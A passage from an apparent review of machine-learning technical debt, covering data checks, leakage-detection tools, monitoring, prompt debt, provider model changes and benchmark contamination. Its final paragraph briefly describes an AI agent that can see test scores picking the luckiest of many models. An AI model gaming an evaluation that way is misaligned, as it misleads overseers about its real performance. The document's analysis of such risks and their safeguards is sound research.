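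Suppose the laboratory's clock runs four hours fast. The 24-hour window then covers results from 28 hours ago to four hours ago. This is still a full day, so the average is still about 5 and every rule passes. But a patient whose five abnormal results all came in the past four hours has a count of 0, so the predicted risk is far too low. A rule against results dated in the future would catch the fault, but only if someone had thought to add it.

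Yang and colleagues planted 28 faults in converted hospital records to test how many faults such checks catch. Their software runs 55 checks, 21 of which compare one stage of the conversion with another or with separate reference information. One of these comparisons checks that a patient whose death appears in the intermediate data also has a death in the final table. The software flagged all 28 faults, but only 13 without the 21 comparisons. A standard quality dashboard for OMOP, a common research format for hospital records, caught five of the nine faults it was run on.

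The same team planted the faults and wrote the checks, so the perfect score mostly shows that the checks work as designed. The drop to 13 is more informative because it suggests that checks on one table at a time miss many faults. The full conversion of the MIMIC records also failed one check because twelve laboratory codes seemed to mix units, but the researchers found only different ways of writing the same quantity.

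### Comparing training with live use

A schema cannot detect training-serving skew if both versions of a feature are plausible, as with a count over the past 24 hours and a count since midnight. Breck and colleagues recommend this procedure:

1. Log a sample of live requests, with the feature values the model received and an identifier for each request.
2. Find the row that the training pipeline produced for the same request.
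3. Compare the two sets of values, which should be identical.
4. Count the features that differ and the number of rows in which each one does.

Comparing only averages and the share of missing values is easier but misses some faults. If a faulty join in the live system gave every patient the next patient's results, the averages would stay the same while nearly every prediction was wrong. Breck and colleagues call comparing training and live features perhaps the most important of their tests and the least implemented. They attribute this partly to its difficulty, and suggest building the test into shared software so that each team doesn't have to write its own.

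A feature store can prevent the mismatch because an engineer defines each feature once, and the store supplies it for both training and live use. *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (2024) adds that a central store lets teams find existing features instead of building them again. *FeatInsight* (2025), a demonstration of one such system by its makers, includes a consistency check before a feature goes live. But if a shared definition is wrong, such as that of the laboratory count, the error affects every model that uses it.

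*Prompt Generation Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline for search, advertising and recommendation that trains on the saved live values instead, with over 99% agreement between training and live features. The effect of the remaining mismatches depends on how they are spread across features. If a model had 200 features and each independently disagreed 1% of the time, about 87% of predictions would have at least one mismatched feature (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). If the same two features were always wrong, every prediction would be affected, but the fault would be much easier to find.

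### Lineage and versions

When a team learns that a feature had wrong values from 14 to 17 September, it needs to know which models were trained on them. Lineage records where each value came from. Versioning stores each dataset with the code and settings that produced it.

Yang and colleagues' software links each record it produces to the original file and row, which an engineer can trace with a command. It also computes a hash of each input file, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes. It names its output folders after the hashes, the settings and the version of the code, so an engineer can tell whether two models used the same data.

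The researchers rebuilt a synthetic dataset four times, varying the number of parallel processes and the order of the input. All 60 output files were identical every time, so a difference in a later build would indicate a change in the data, settings or code. They also examined two published conversions of a 100-patient sample of the MIMIC records. One had no field for the source row, and the other kept row identifiers for 95% of events but did not name the tables those rows came from.

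Tracing a value's lineage does not show whether the value is right. An engineer who traced a suspicious lactate of 4 back to the laboratory's file would find a 4 there too. Lineage also does not make training repeatable, because training on the data in a random order can produce a different model each time. Breck and colleagues recommend removing as much of this randomness as possible, so that engineers can tell whether a change in the feature code has changed the model.

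### Staged release

Breck and colleagues advise releasing a new model in stages:

1. An automatic check compares the new model with the previous one and with a fixed minimum standard.
2. Engineers confirm that the live software can load the model and make predictions on live data.
3. The new model handles a small share of requests while the old one handles the rest.
4. The share grows if the new model behaves sensibly, and engineers switch back to the old model if it does not.

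Both comparisons in the first step are necessary. If the hospital accepted any model whose AUROC was no more than 0.01 below the previous model's, ten releases that each lost 0.008 would all pass, and the AUROC would fall from 0.85 to 0.77. A fixed minimum of 0.80 would stop the seventh release.

Staged release is good at catching technical failures, such as a model that needs a newer version of the live software. It is much worse at catching bad predictions when outcomes are rare. At the hospital with 20 deaths a month, if the model scored only 5% of patients, about one death a month would occur among them, so detecting a ten-point fall in recall would take more than 11 years instead of seven months. A website that records within seconds whether people click could detect such a fall much sooner.

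Many of the Google teams used staged release, usually because their existing software made it easy. One team without such software tried it once and found it so painful that they said they would never do it again.

### Alerts and what people do with them

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 people who work on machine-learning systems. Of the respondents, 77% monitored their live systems (47% automatically, 19% by hand, 9% through user feedback and 2% by a combination of methods). Finding and fixing a problem took one or two days for 44% of respondents and three days or more for about 40%. Those who described difficulties with monitoring complained of the extra work, the effort needed to set alert thresholds, and fatigue from false alarms. The researchers recruited through social media, direct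 messages and a paid survey site, and over half the respondents had three years' experience or less with machine learning, so the percentages may not hold for the industry as a whole.

For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) held seven group discussions with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industry and online retail. Four of the seven groups relied mainly on manual work, with basic tracking that they rarely acted on. Only one had an established monitoring platform. The researchers counted the sessions in which teams systematically recorded each kind of information:

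| Information recorded | Sessions (of 7) |
|---|---|
| Statistics on predictions, such as the share of positives | 6 |
| Statistics on live features, such as missing values | 5 |
| Outcomes, such as conversion rates | 4 |
| Expected ranges for features | 2 |
| Descriptions of source tables, such as schemas | 2 |
| Lineage graphs | 2 |

Most of these teams could see that predictions had changed but had few records to explain why. Leest and colleagues write that when an alert goes off, people have to match error messages across systems and contact the teams that supply the data. In three sessions, the system's own actions hid the outcomes the team needed to judge it, as happens in hospitals when an alert leads to treatment. Leest and colleagues also cite a survey in which 77% of respondents had no monitoring tools or only ones they had built themselves. This is consistent with the finding that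 77% monitor their systems, because a team that uses its own script could belong to both groups.

There is little evidence on whether monitoring tools work in live systems. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 57 of them from outside the academic literature. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or in controlled conditions, and nine evaluated it in live use. No source covered a whole system from data preparation to the final application, so engineers have to combine several tools to trace a fault from end to end.

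### Tools that look for leakage in code

Static analysis software examines a program without running it. To find leakage, it works out which rows of data have contributed to each variable. Suppose a script loads 5,000 admissions, fills missing lactate values with the median of all 5,000, splits the patients into training and test sets, and fits a model. The median depends on every row, including those that later become test data, so the software flags the median calculation.

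AlOmar, DeMario and colleagues (2025), in *LeakageDetector*, built a plug-in for a popular Python code editor that does this. It looks for three faults:

| Fault | What the plug-in detects | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | The same data in the training and test sets | Split the data before resampling |
| Repeated testing | One test set used in several evaluations | Load new test data for each evaluation |
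| Shared preparation | Training and test data transformed together | Split the data before the transformation |

The plug-in only outlines repairs, and the engineer has to finish them. For repeated testing, it renames the variable and adds a reminder to load new test data, which the engineer still has to find.

Eight volunteers tried AlOmar and colleagues' leakage-detection plug-in on 31 files after an hour's tutorial. Most were satisfied with it, but some were less happy with its repairs. The developers did not measure how accurately the plug-in detects leakage, and relied on the published accuracy of the older tool they built it on.

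Abstract interpretation is a more formal kind of static analysis that steps through a program using descriptions in place of real values, such as "computed from training rows" or "computed from both training and test rows". AlOmar and colleagues mention a version that its developers evaluated on 2,111 notebooks from the prediction-contest site Kaggle. Roth reports a precision of 93% for a 2025 version, so about 7 in 100 warnings were false. Precision does not measure how many leaks the tool missed. Contest notebooks may be easier to analyse than a hospital pipeline, where much of the preparation happens in database queries before any Python code runs.

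These tools do not rank leaks by their harm. Filling in missing values with a median from all the data and choosing genes using data that included the test patients both count as shared preparation. The first did almost no harm in Sharma's benchmark, while the second made a modest blood test for Parkinson's disease look almost perfect. Engineers who see many harmless warnings may dismiss a serious one.

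#### What the code does not show

AlOmar and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts people's yearly salaries from data that include their monthly salaries. Even if the code splits the data correctly, prepares the training set separately and tests once, the result is worthless because the monthly salary is nearly the answer. You can't tell this from the program alone. The antibiotics feature in the sepsis model is the same kind of leak, and finding it takes someone who knows why doctors prescribe antibiotics.

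Software that examines the data can help find the most obvious leaks. The TensorFlow guide lists labels used as features among the problems its tool can help find. A column that predicts the outcome almost perfectly is easy to notice, but a weaker leak looks like any other good feature.

Code analysis has the same difficulty with repeated records. The same command to split rows at random is correct if each row is a different patient and wrong if each patient has 50 rows.

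### Libraries that refuse a leaky call

A library can also prevent some leaks by blocking the code that causes them. Roth's *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* proposes letting a program assess a model on the held-out test data only once per session. Under this rule, ordinary code that fits two models and scores both on the test data would stop at the second score.

Roth compares this with an earlier method called the reusable holdout, which allows repeated tests but adds controlled noise so that each one reveals little about the data. Allowing only one test is less flexible but easier for software to enforce. The limit applies only within a session, so a researcher could start a new session after a bad result and try again. It also has no effect on a leaky column or a split by the wrong unit. Roth's measurement of the gain from choosing models by test score is an estimate of what the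 rule could prevent. Only a study of people using the library would show how much it does prevent.

*bioLeak* (Korkmaz, 2026), a package for the statistical language R, takes a similar approach for biomedical data. The user first chooses whether to split the data by patient, laboratory batch, study or time. The package then fills in missing values, scales the data and selects features separately for each training set. After fitting the model, it checks for duplicates, features that reveal the outcome, and links between the split and the batch. It can also shuffle the outcomes and check whether the model still scores above chance, which would suggest a problem.

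Korkmaz demonstrates the package on 40 simulated people with three measurements each. When the features are random noise, the AUROC is 0.54. Korkmaz then adds a feature that contains each person's average outcome, and the AUROC rises to 0.92, even though each person's records are still all on one side of the split. Splitting by person therefore does not protect against a leaky feature. The package also relies on the researcher to name the right unit, and it cannot split by patient if the data have no column that identifies patients.

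### Language models as reviewers

Static analysis needs the code, which many researchers don't publish. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (Varga, 2026) tests whether language models can find leakage from the text of a paper. Varga gave six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, a drone study of rescue signals that Varga criticises in another paper. The prompt was to examine the evaluation and decide whether the results were free from leakage. All six answered that the same people were probably in both the training and test data, citing the nearly perfect scores and the way training and test accuracy rose together.

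The test is too small to show how useful such reviewers would be. It used only one paper, which was flawed, so a model that flagged every paper for leakage would have done just as well. Asking directly about leakage also made the task easier than an ordinary review. False alarms matter a lot when most papers are sound. Suppose 20 of 100 papers have leakage, and a reviewer flags all 20 as well as 30% of the other 80. Only 20 of its 44 alarms, or about 45%, would be correct.

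A reviewer that reads only the text also cannot find errors that appear only in the code, such as those in the civil-war papers. Other researchers have combined language models with code analysis. Roth mentions an extension of LeakageDetector, also from 2025, that uses a language model to suggest corrections.

| Tool | What its makers tested it on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LeakageDetector | 31 files and 8 volunteers | Mostly satisfied users, accuracy not measured |
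| Abstract interpretation | 2,111 notebooks for one version | 93% precision for a 2025 version |
| bioLeak, worked example | 40 invented people | AUROC of 0.54, or 0.92 with a planted leak |
| Six language models | One flawed paper | All six found the leak |

### Checklists for researchers

A checklist can cover what a column means, which code analysis cannot determine. Kapoor and Narayanan designed the model info sheet, a 21-question form for researchers to publish alongside a paper. On it, researchers have to explain why the test data did not influence training, why each feature is legitimate, and why the test data represent the population that the paper makes claims about. A researcher predicting sepsis would have to explain in writing why using antibiotics as a feature is legitimate, and a reviewer could challenge the explanation.

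Kapoor and Narayanan applied the form to the four flawed civil-war papers and found that it would have revealed every type of leakage in them, but they already knew what the errors were. The original researchers presumably thought their methods were sound and might have answered wrongly with confidence. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that wrong answers could falsely reassure reviewers, that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, and that subtle leaks may escape if neither the researchers nor the reviewers know much about machine learning.

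Other checklists cover more than leakage. Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on the 32 questions in *REFORMS*, which range from a study's goal to the limits of its claims. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, has 27 items for studies of clinical prediction models. Researchers who follow it report who was eligible, how and when they assessed the outcome, and how they handled missing data. Johnson and colleagues lacked these details when they tried to rebuild published cohorts.

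Kapoor and Narayanan write that checklists have improved reporting in the few fields that have adopted them. Better reporting makes errors easier to find but does not necessarily reduce them. To measure whether checklists reduce leakage, researchers would need to check the code behind papers published before and after a journal introduced one. The interviews about the ML Test Score offer a little evidence that questions can change what people do. One team was sure that its speech system could not be biased, because it only handled "vectors of numbers". When Breck and colleagues asked how well the system worked for speakers of African American Vernacular English, the team agreed that it had more to do.

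### Shared cohort and task definitions

Researchers can also publish a cohort definition as a file that software can run. For the sepsis model, the file would specify the entry rule, the exclusions, the prediction time and the follow-up window. Another team could then run the same file on its own records instead of interpreting a written description.

Yang and colleagues mention two projects that work with MEDS, a standard format that stores each patient's history as a series of events. ACES is software for defining cohorts and prediction tasks, and MEDS-DEV shares task definitions and ways of training models.

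An exact definition can still select different patients in different databases. Yang and colleagues converted records from three sources and counted the rows to which they could assign a standard code:

| Source | Measurements with a standard code | Drug records with a standard code |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | 25.7% | 74.5% |
| Johns Hopkins | 97.1% | 86.7% |
| University of Colorado | 100.0% | 99.1% |

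A task definition that used only standard codes would run on all three without an error, but it could miss many of the measurements in MIMIC. The shared format keeps each hospital's own codes for unmatched rows, so researchers can add those codes to the definition, but they must do so separately for each hospital. A shared definition can also be flawed, so if everyone uses a label that dates sepsis from the doctor's orders, their results will be comparable but equally misleading.

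### Rules from regulators

American medical-device rules used to make frequent retraining difficult, because a significant change to a device could require a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration. The agency now lets manufacturers seek approval for changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

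A sepsis model's plan might allow retraining every three months if the AUROC on recent patients is at least 0.80. This prevents untested updates, but it could also block a useful one if treatment prompted by the alerts makes the model look worse than it is. The plan also covers only the manufacturer's own changes, so it does not cover a hospital laboratory changing its units.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires high-risk systems to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers of these systems have to examine their assumptions about what the data measure, which should include whether a label such as health costs is a fair substitute for illness. If a system continues to learn after release, they also have to reduce the risk that its biased outputs will affect its later inputs. As in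 the United States, changes the provider planned and had assessed in advance do not require a new assessment.

The Act originally applied most of the high-risk rules from August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so suppliers should check the version in force. The requirements are also general. An engineer cannot tell from a phrase such as "sufficiently representative" whether to include patients whom the emergency department sent home.

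### Faults and remedies

The table matches the faults with the remedies and marks where there is no tool for a fault.

| Fault | Remedy | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| An update breaks predictions that used to be right | Comparison with the old model, staged release | Harm to other models that use the output |
| Undeclared consumers | No automatic tool; access limits and lists of users | Anyone who copies the output without asking |
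| A supplier changes an input | Schema checks, comparisons between stages, lineage | Wrong values that look plausible |
| Training-serving skew | Logged comparisons, feature stores | A shared definition that is wrong |
| Test data used in preparation or model choice | Static analysis, libraries that allow one test | Repeated attempts in new sessions |
| A column that reveals the outcome | No tool for subtle cases; data scans for obvious ones, info sheets | Leaks that only a specialist would recognise |
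| Information from the future | Joins that check availability times | Databases that do not record those times |
| The same patient in training and test data | Splits by patient, identity audits | Data with no patient identifier |
| A poor or changing label | No tool; reporting checklists, shared definitions | A clear definition of the wrong outcome |
| A cohort that differs from real use | Shared definitions, reporting checklists | Patients missing before researchers receive the data |
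| A changing population | Monitoring, planned updates | Declines that show only in late or rare outcomes |
| Feedback loops | No automatic tool; hold-out sets, added randomness | Loops between systems that different teams own |

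## Systems built on language models

Schema checks, lineage and staged release suit teams that train their own models and decide when to replace them. Many teams now do neither. They send text to a general language model run by a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and pay for each request. The text includes a prompt, the instructions that tell the model what to do. The company, called the provider, controls the training data and the model's weights, and it can switch the model off. Most of the 2015 categories survive in a new form:

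| Category | Form in an application that uses a provider's model |
|---|---|
| Entanglement | Any word of a prompt can affect the whole answer, and the best wording depends on the model |
| Correction cascades | The prompt for one request compensates for errors in an earlier one |
| Undeclared consumers | The provider does not know which applications rely on a habit of its model |
| Data dependencies | The provider updates or retires the model |
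| Glue code | Code turns free text into fields that other software can read |
| Configuration | Settings stay at the provider's default, which can change |

### One change of wording in three steps

Suppose the hospital wants to search nursing notes for signs of infection. Its application makes up to three requests for each patient:

1. The model reads the past day's notes and lists the signs of infection in a fixed format.
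2. The model reads the list and rates the risk as low, medium or high.
3. If the risk is medium or high, the model writes a message to the doctor.

One patient's notes mention shivering, a cough, a sore wound, poor appetite and, in the last line, new confusion. To save money, an engineer adds "Keep the list short" to the first prompt. The model now lists three signs and leaves out the confusion. The second request returns "low", a fair rating of those three signs, so the application never makes the third. Every answer has the right format, so there is no error message, and the doctor is not notified, just as for a healthy patient.

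If each of the three steps was right for 95% of infected patients before the wording changed, and the errors were independent, the application alerted doctors to 0.95³, or 86%, of them. If the new wording makes the first step right for only 85%, the application alerts doctors to 77%.

When nurses report missed patients, another engineer adds "The list may be incomplete, so choose the higher rating if unsure" to the second prompt, creating a correction cascade. Months later, the provider replaces the model with a version that lists all five signs despite the instruction to be brief. The second prompt still contains the added instruction, and doctors start getting messages about patients with a cough. The new version may also put a polite sentence before its list. If the hospital's code cannot read that answer and records an empty list instead, every patient is rated low risk.

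A length limit did similar harm in the programming assistant Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, in April 2026 engineers added a line to the assistant's prompt that limited the text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of tests had shown no loss. After users complained about quality, the engineers ran a wider set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop with two models. The engineers withdrew the line four days after its release.

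Such effects are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in a score from 80% to 77% at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about 2,900 test cases for each version, or fewer if it runs both versions on the same cases. Two other changes from the same spring made the search harder. Engineers lowered the default for how long the model reasons, and a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. The bug passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline.

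*From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting* (2026) uses the term "prompt debt" for prompts without owners or tests, phrases whose purpose nobody remembers, and wording that suits only one version of a model. It argues that most of this debt goes unnoticed, because a team that never wrote down what a prompt should achieve cannot tell when it stops working. According to *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026), Tafreshipour and colleagues found that developers also frequently leave prompt changes out of their commit messages.

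The code around the prompt also has weaknesses. In *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025) defined five bad practices in code that calls a language model. Their detector, whose warnings were correct 86% of the time, found these practices in 60.5% of 200 open-source systems. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) extended the search to 692 projects, where the most common fault was leaving settings out of the request. The provider's default then applies, so a new default changes the application's behavior without any edit to its code.

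### When the provider changes the model

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites another of the study's results as evidence of silent change, a fall from 52% to 10% in the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly. However, extra text around working code can make it fail this test, and the change was not strictly silent because the study compared two explicitly different versions.

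Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes in language-model services whose names stayed the same. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible token a probability. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the letter "x" to 189 services from ten providers and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. These probabilities vary a little between identical requests, so the researchers compared averages over successive days and reported a change only when the difference was far outside the usual variation.

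The researchers found 37 suspected changes, an average of 0.86 per service per year of monitoring. None was at OpenAI, and 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download. A team that runs such a model itself can keep it unchanged, but a team that rents it cannot be sure it stays the same. The method does not show what caused a change or whether the answers got worse, and the two providers that replied to the researchers' questions would not give details.

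#### Upgrades that the provider announces

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked each of three successive OpenAI models 900 public test questions, 50 times per question, in July and August 2026. Sheng and Lu's comparisons of model versions could not separate real losses from lucky guesses, but 50 answers give a success rate for each question. Xu and Wu counted a question as reliably worse only if its success rate fell by at least 20 points and the fall was unlikely to be chance. When they shuffled the version labels at random, the procedure found no reliable changes.

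| Upgrade | Test | Average score | Reliably better | Reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
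| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Nearly all of the last drop came from formatting, and it shrank to 0.04 points under scoring that ignores surface formatting. A person reading the answers might see no difference, but the hospital's code, which needs a bare list, could stop working. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were often right only some of the time, so the shares would probably be smaller on easier work.

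Some teams use a language model to produce labels, for example to judge whether a search result is relevant. Upgrading the model then changes how the labels are assigned. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) reports that Qwen 3.0 misjudged 22.6% of the cases that Qwen 2.5 had judged correctly.

The prompt usually has to change along with the model. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), a company's account of replacing models roughly every 12 months, warns against judging a new model with a prompt that does not suit it. Suppose the hospital's prompt scores 80% with the old model and 78% with the new one, but a rewritten prompt would score 84% with the new one. An engineer who tested the new model only with the original prompt would keep the old model and miss the four-point improvement.

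#### Models that stop answering

Sculley and colleagues' defence against an unstable input was to keep a frozen copy, which is impossible once a provider retires a model that only it can run. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied 3,933 changes to public code on GitHub linked to models that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had already switched off. An estimated 82% of the genuine moves to another model came after the shutdown date.

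Kim describes these applications as already failing, which is too strong. Two readers classed 40% of a sample of late moves as repairs to live systems and 45% as planned changes that mentioned no breakdown. However, the data leave out applications that nobody repaired. Longer notice seems to help. About 89% of moves away from Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice, were late, against 13% for an OpenAI service with a year's notice. Leaving that service required a rewrite rather than a new model name, which may itself have encouraged planning.

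The repairs were mostly small. A typical application that used only prompts needed six new lines, and 94% of the moves to a new model involved editing source code, because developers had written the model's name directly into it. About 8% of the applications had failed silently. One program for identifying dog breeds caught the error from the retired model and returned a fixed answer, so it identified everything as a golden retriever. Only 4.5% of the change messages mentioned tests that might reveal different answers from the new model.

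Chishti and colleagues propose that teams write down what the model must do, group test prompts by risk, and block an upgrade if any group falls below its threshold. The hospital might have one group for the format of the list and another for notes that mention confusion. A team can delay an announced upgrade this way until the provider shuts down the old model. If the provider changes the model without notice, the new behaviour reaches users before the tests run. Chishti and colleagues tried the idea by hand on 25 prompts with a few runs each, so its effect on real failures is unknown.

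### Debt in comments and debt in theory

Aljohani and Do (2025), in *PromptDebt*, searched Python files that use language-model services, collected in January 2024. Of 340,840 comments, 6,042 (1.8%) admitted technical debt. They sorted 998 of these by hand:

| Subject of the admission | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 66 | 6.6% |
| Model settings | 45 | 4.5% |
| Frameworks that connect prompts, models and tools | 43 | 4.3% |
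| Cost | 21 | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning and examples for the model | 6 | 0.6% |

Prompts are the largest source of debt specific to language models, but the five groups of such debt make up only 18% of the admissions in the sample. If prompt debt mostly goes unnoticed, comments will also understate it.

Selvanayagam and colleagues found code comments in which developers admitted they were waiting for changes to other people's software, such as "TODO: Remove once accelerate is updated", where accelerate is a library. They assigned 22.4% of the comments they classified, or about 32 of 143, to three new kinds of debt, but give the share as 15% elsewhere in the paper. Developers had removed the first admission of debt in a file in only 4.2% of cases, the same figure as for ordinary software, so this persistence is not peculiar to language models.

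Debt in agent frameworks is much less well measured. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next steps and uses tools, such as a search engine or a database. Shany and colleagues will count admissions of technical debt in five agent frameworks and test whether those with more admissions use more energy. Their paper is a registered report, a research plan that reviewers assess before the results exist. A correlation across five frameworks will be weak evidence.

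Two other works offer theory without field data. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt*, reason about the form that 31 known kinds of debt would take in an agent, such as inconsistent memory or one agent's error spreading to others. Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026), in *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax*, separate debt, which a team can repay, from a "stochastic tax", the recurring cost of testing, retrying and correcting a system that may do the same task differently each time. They add up eight such costs for a period and divide by the number of completed tasks. The distinction is useful because the tax continues after the debt is repaid. If the hospital tidied its prompts, it would reduce its debt, but someone would still have to check a sample of the messages to doctors. So far the model has been tested only on a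 simulated accounts department.

### Benchmark contamination

Teams often choose a model by its scores on benchmarks, which are public sets of test questions. Data leakage in these tests is called benchmark contamination, and it can happen during training or testing.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that benchmark material accidentally entered a model's training data. The team had prepared training text by paraphrasing training questions from 25 benchmarks. Their software selected the training portions by name and mistakenly included material from four benchmarks. One was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model's score on a GPQA subset rose from 32.3 to 43.4 during a late phase of training. Routine monitoring gave no warning because the rise was gradual and similar to gains on other tests.

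The team now checks every dataset against an approved list and searches the training text for runs of words that also appear in its tests. This search can miss paraphrases, so the approved list is probably the more important defence.

*BenchChecker* (2026) measured how contamination affects scores on tests that ask models to fix software bugs. Excluding contaminated cases lowered the ten leading scores by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench. These falls are relative, so an 11.8% fall would reduce a score of 70% to about 62%. On SWE-bench Verified, scores fell by more than 20% for bugs that take one to four hours to fix and by less than 10% for quicker ones.

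*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found leaked test questions in public base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. After seeing a few questions from a test, some of these models wrote out others from the same test, complete with options and answers. The paper proposes marking every leaked question wrong rather than excluding it. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, including nine of ten that leaked, excluding the leaked questions gives 61 out of 90, or 68%, while marking them wrong gives 61%. The 61% is a lower bound, since the model might have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them before. Using the 68% assumes that the leaked questions were as hard as the rest.

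#### Answers found by search

A model with web access can find the answer during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results with the benchmark's name in the URL, pages that reveal context for a question, and pages that contain both the question and its answer.

Forecasting tests are especially prone to leakage, because researchers often ask models to "predict" events that have already happened. *OracleProto* (2026) filtered search results by date and content, then checked 10,000 of the results that passed. A language model flagged 137 of them, or 1.37%, as stating facts from after the forecast's supposed date. Human reviewers confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the others.

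At that rate, if a model reads 50 results for each question and leaks occur at random, about half of the questions will have at least one leaked result (1 − 0.9863⁵⁰). The real share is probably lower because leaks tend to cluster. Many leaked facts will also not answer the question.

Filtering by a page's date has the same flaw as joining hospital records by event time. A page from March can contain a sentence added in June. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) therefore adds three defences to the date filter: a language model that reads the results for later information, limits on the dates that other tools can return, and a block on websites that publish the outcomes. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), which tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo, supports searching stored copies of old pages instead.

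#### Knowledge of later events

A model's training data can also contain the outcome it is asked to predict. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) compares the date an event's outcome became known with the date the model's training data end. A model whose data run to 2025 may recall, rather than predict, whether a country entered a recession in 2023. Questions about events after the training data end avoid this leakage, but researchers have to wait for the outcomes.

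*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore later events does not work, because models cannot reliably judge which of their knowledge is too recent. The paper presents a system that checks each claim in the model's reasoning and makes a new forecast from the claims that pass. It evaluates the system on 2,769 yes-or-no forecasts with three models. In a separate check on share rankings, basketball salaries and legal cases, accuracy fell most on the tasks that depended most on later information. The size of the drop roughly measures how much of the original accuracy came from leakage.

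### Code that AI writes

AI agents could make technical debt much faster to repay. In Fowler's example, a five-day clean-up saved time overall only by the third feature. If an agent did the clean-up in half a day, it would save time on the first feature, which would take 4.5 days including the clean-up instead of six.

Jarred Sumner describes a far larger job in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, had about 535,000 lines of code in the language Zig. One engineer supervising Anthropic's Claude moved it to Rust in 11 days. The speed shows that rewriting code now requires less work, although it will take longer to learn how much work the new code is to maintain.

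*Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 sources and concluded that language models often add to familiar kinds of technical debt, especially in code, design and documentation. It also describes "fast-integration debt", which builds up when developers accept generated code faster than they can understand it. One of its sources, an analysis by the company GitClear of 211 million lines of code written from 2020 to 2024, found that duplication rose, reuse fell, and copied code overtook reused code for the first time.

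Seventy-three of the 104 sources are blogs, industry reports and similar material. GitClear's data end before agents could attempt anything like the Bun rewrite, and a trend over those years does not prove that AI was the cause. *A Survey on Large Language Model Impact on Software Evolvability and Maintainability* (2026) also collects evidence of benefits, including better detection and repair of faults. Both effects can be real, because the same tool can write careless code and help fix it.

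Finding a fault is often harder than repairing it. At least 43% of the changes in Kim's full set of 5,139 carried a note crediting an AI coding assistant, yet most moves away from retired models came late. Agents may help find faults too. When Anthropic had two of its models review the code containing its reasoning bug, along with the related code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

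Leakage is harder for an agent to catch, because leaky analysis code can run without errors. Varga's test of language models as reviewers gives little evidence of whether an agent would notice a leak in its own code. There is also reason to expect agents to create new leaks, because an agent that aims for a high score can try dozens of models in an hour and, if it can see the test score, will keep the one that scored best partly by luck. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the test data where the agent cannot read them.

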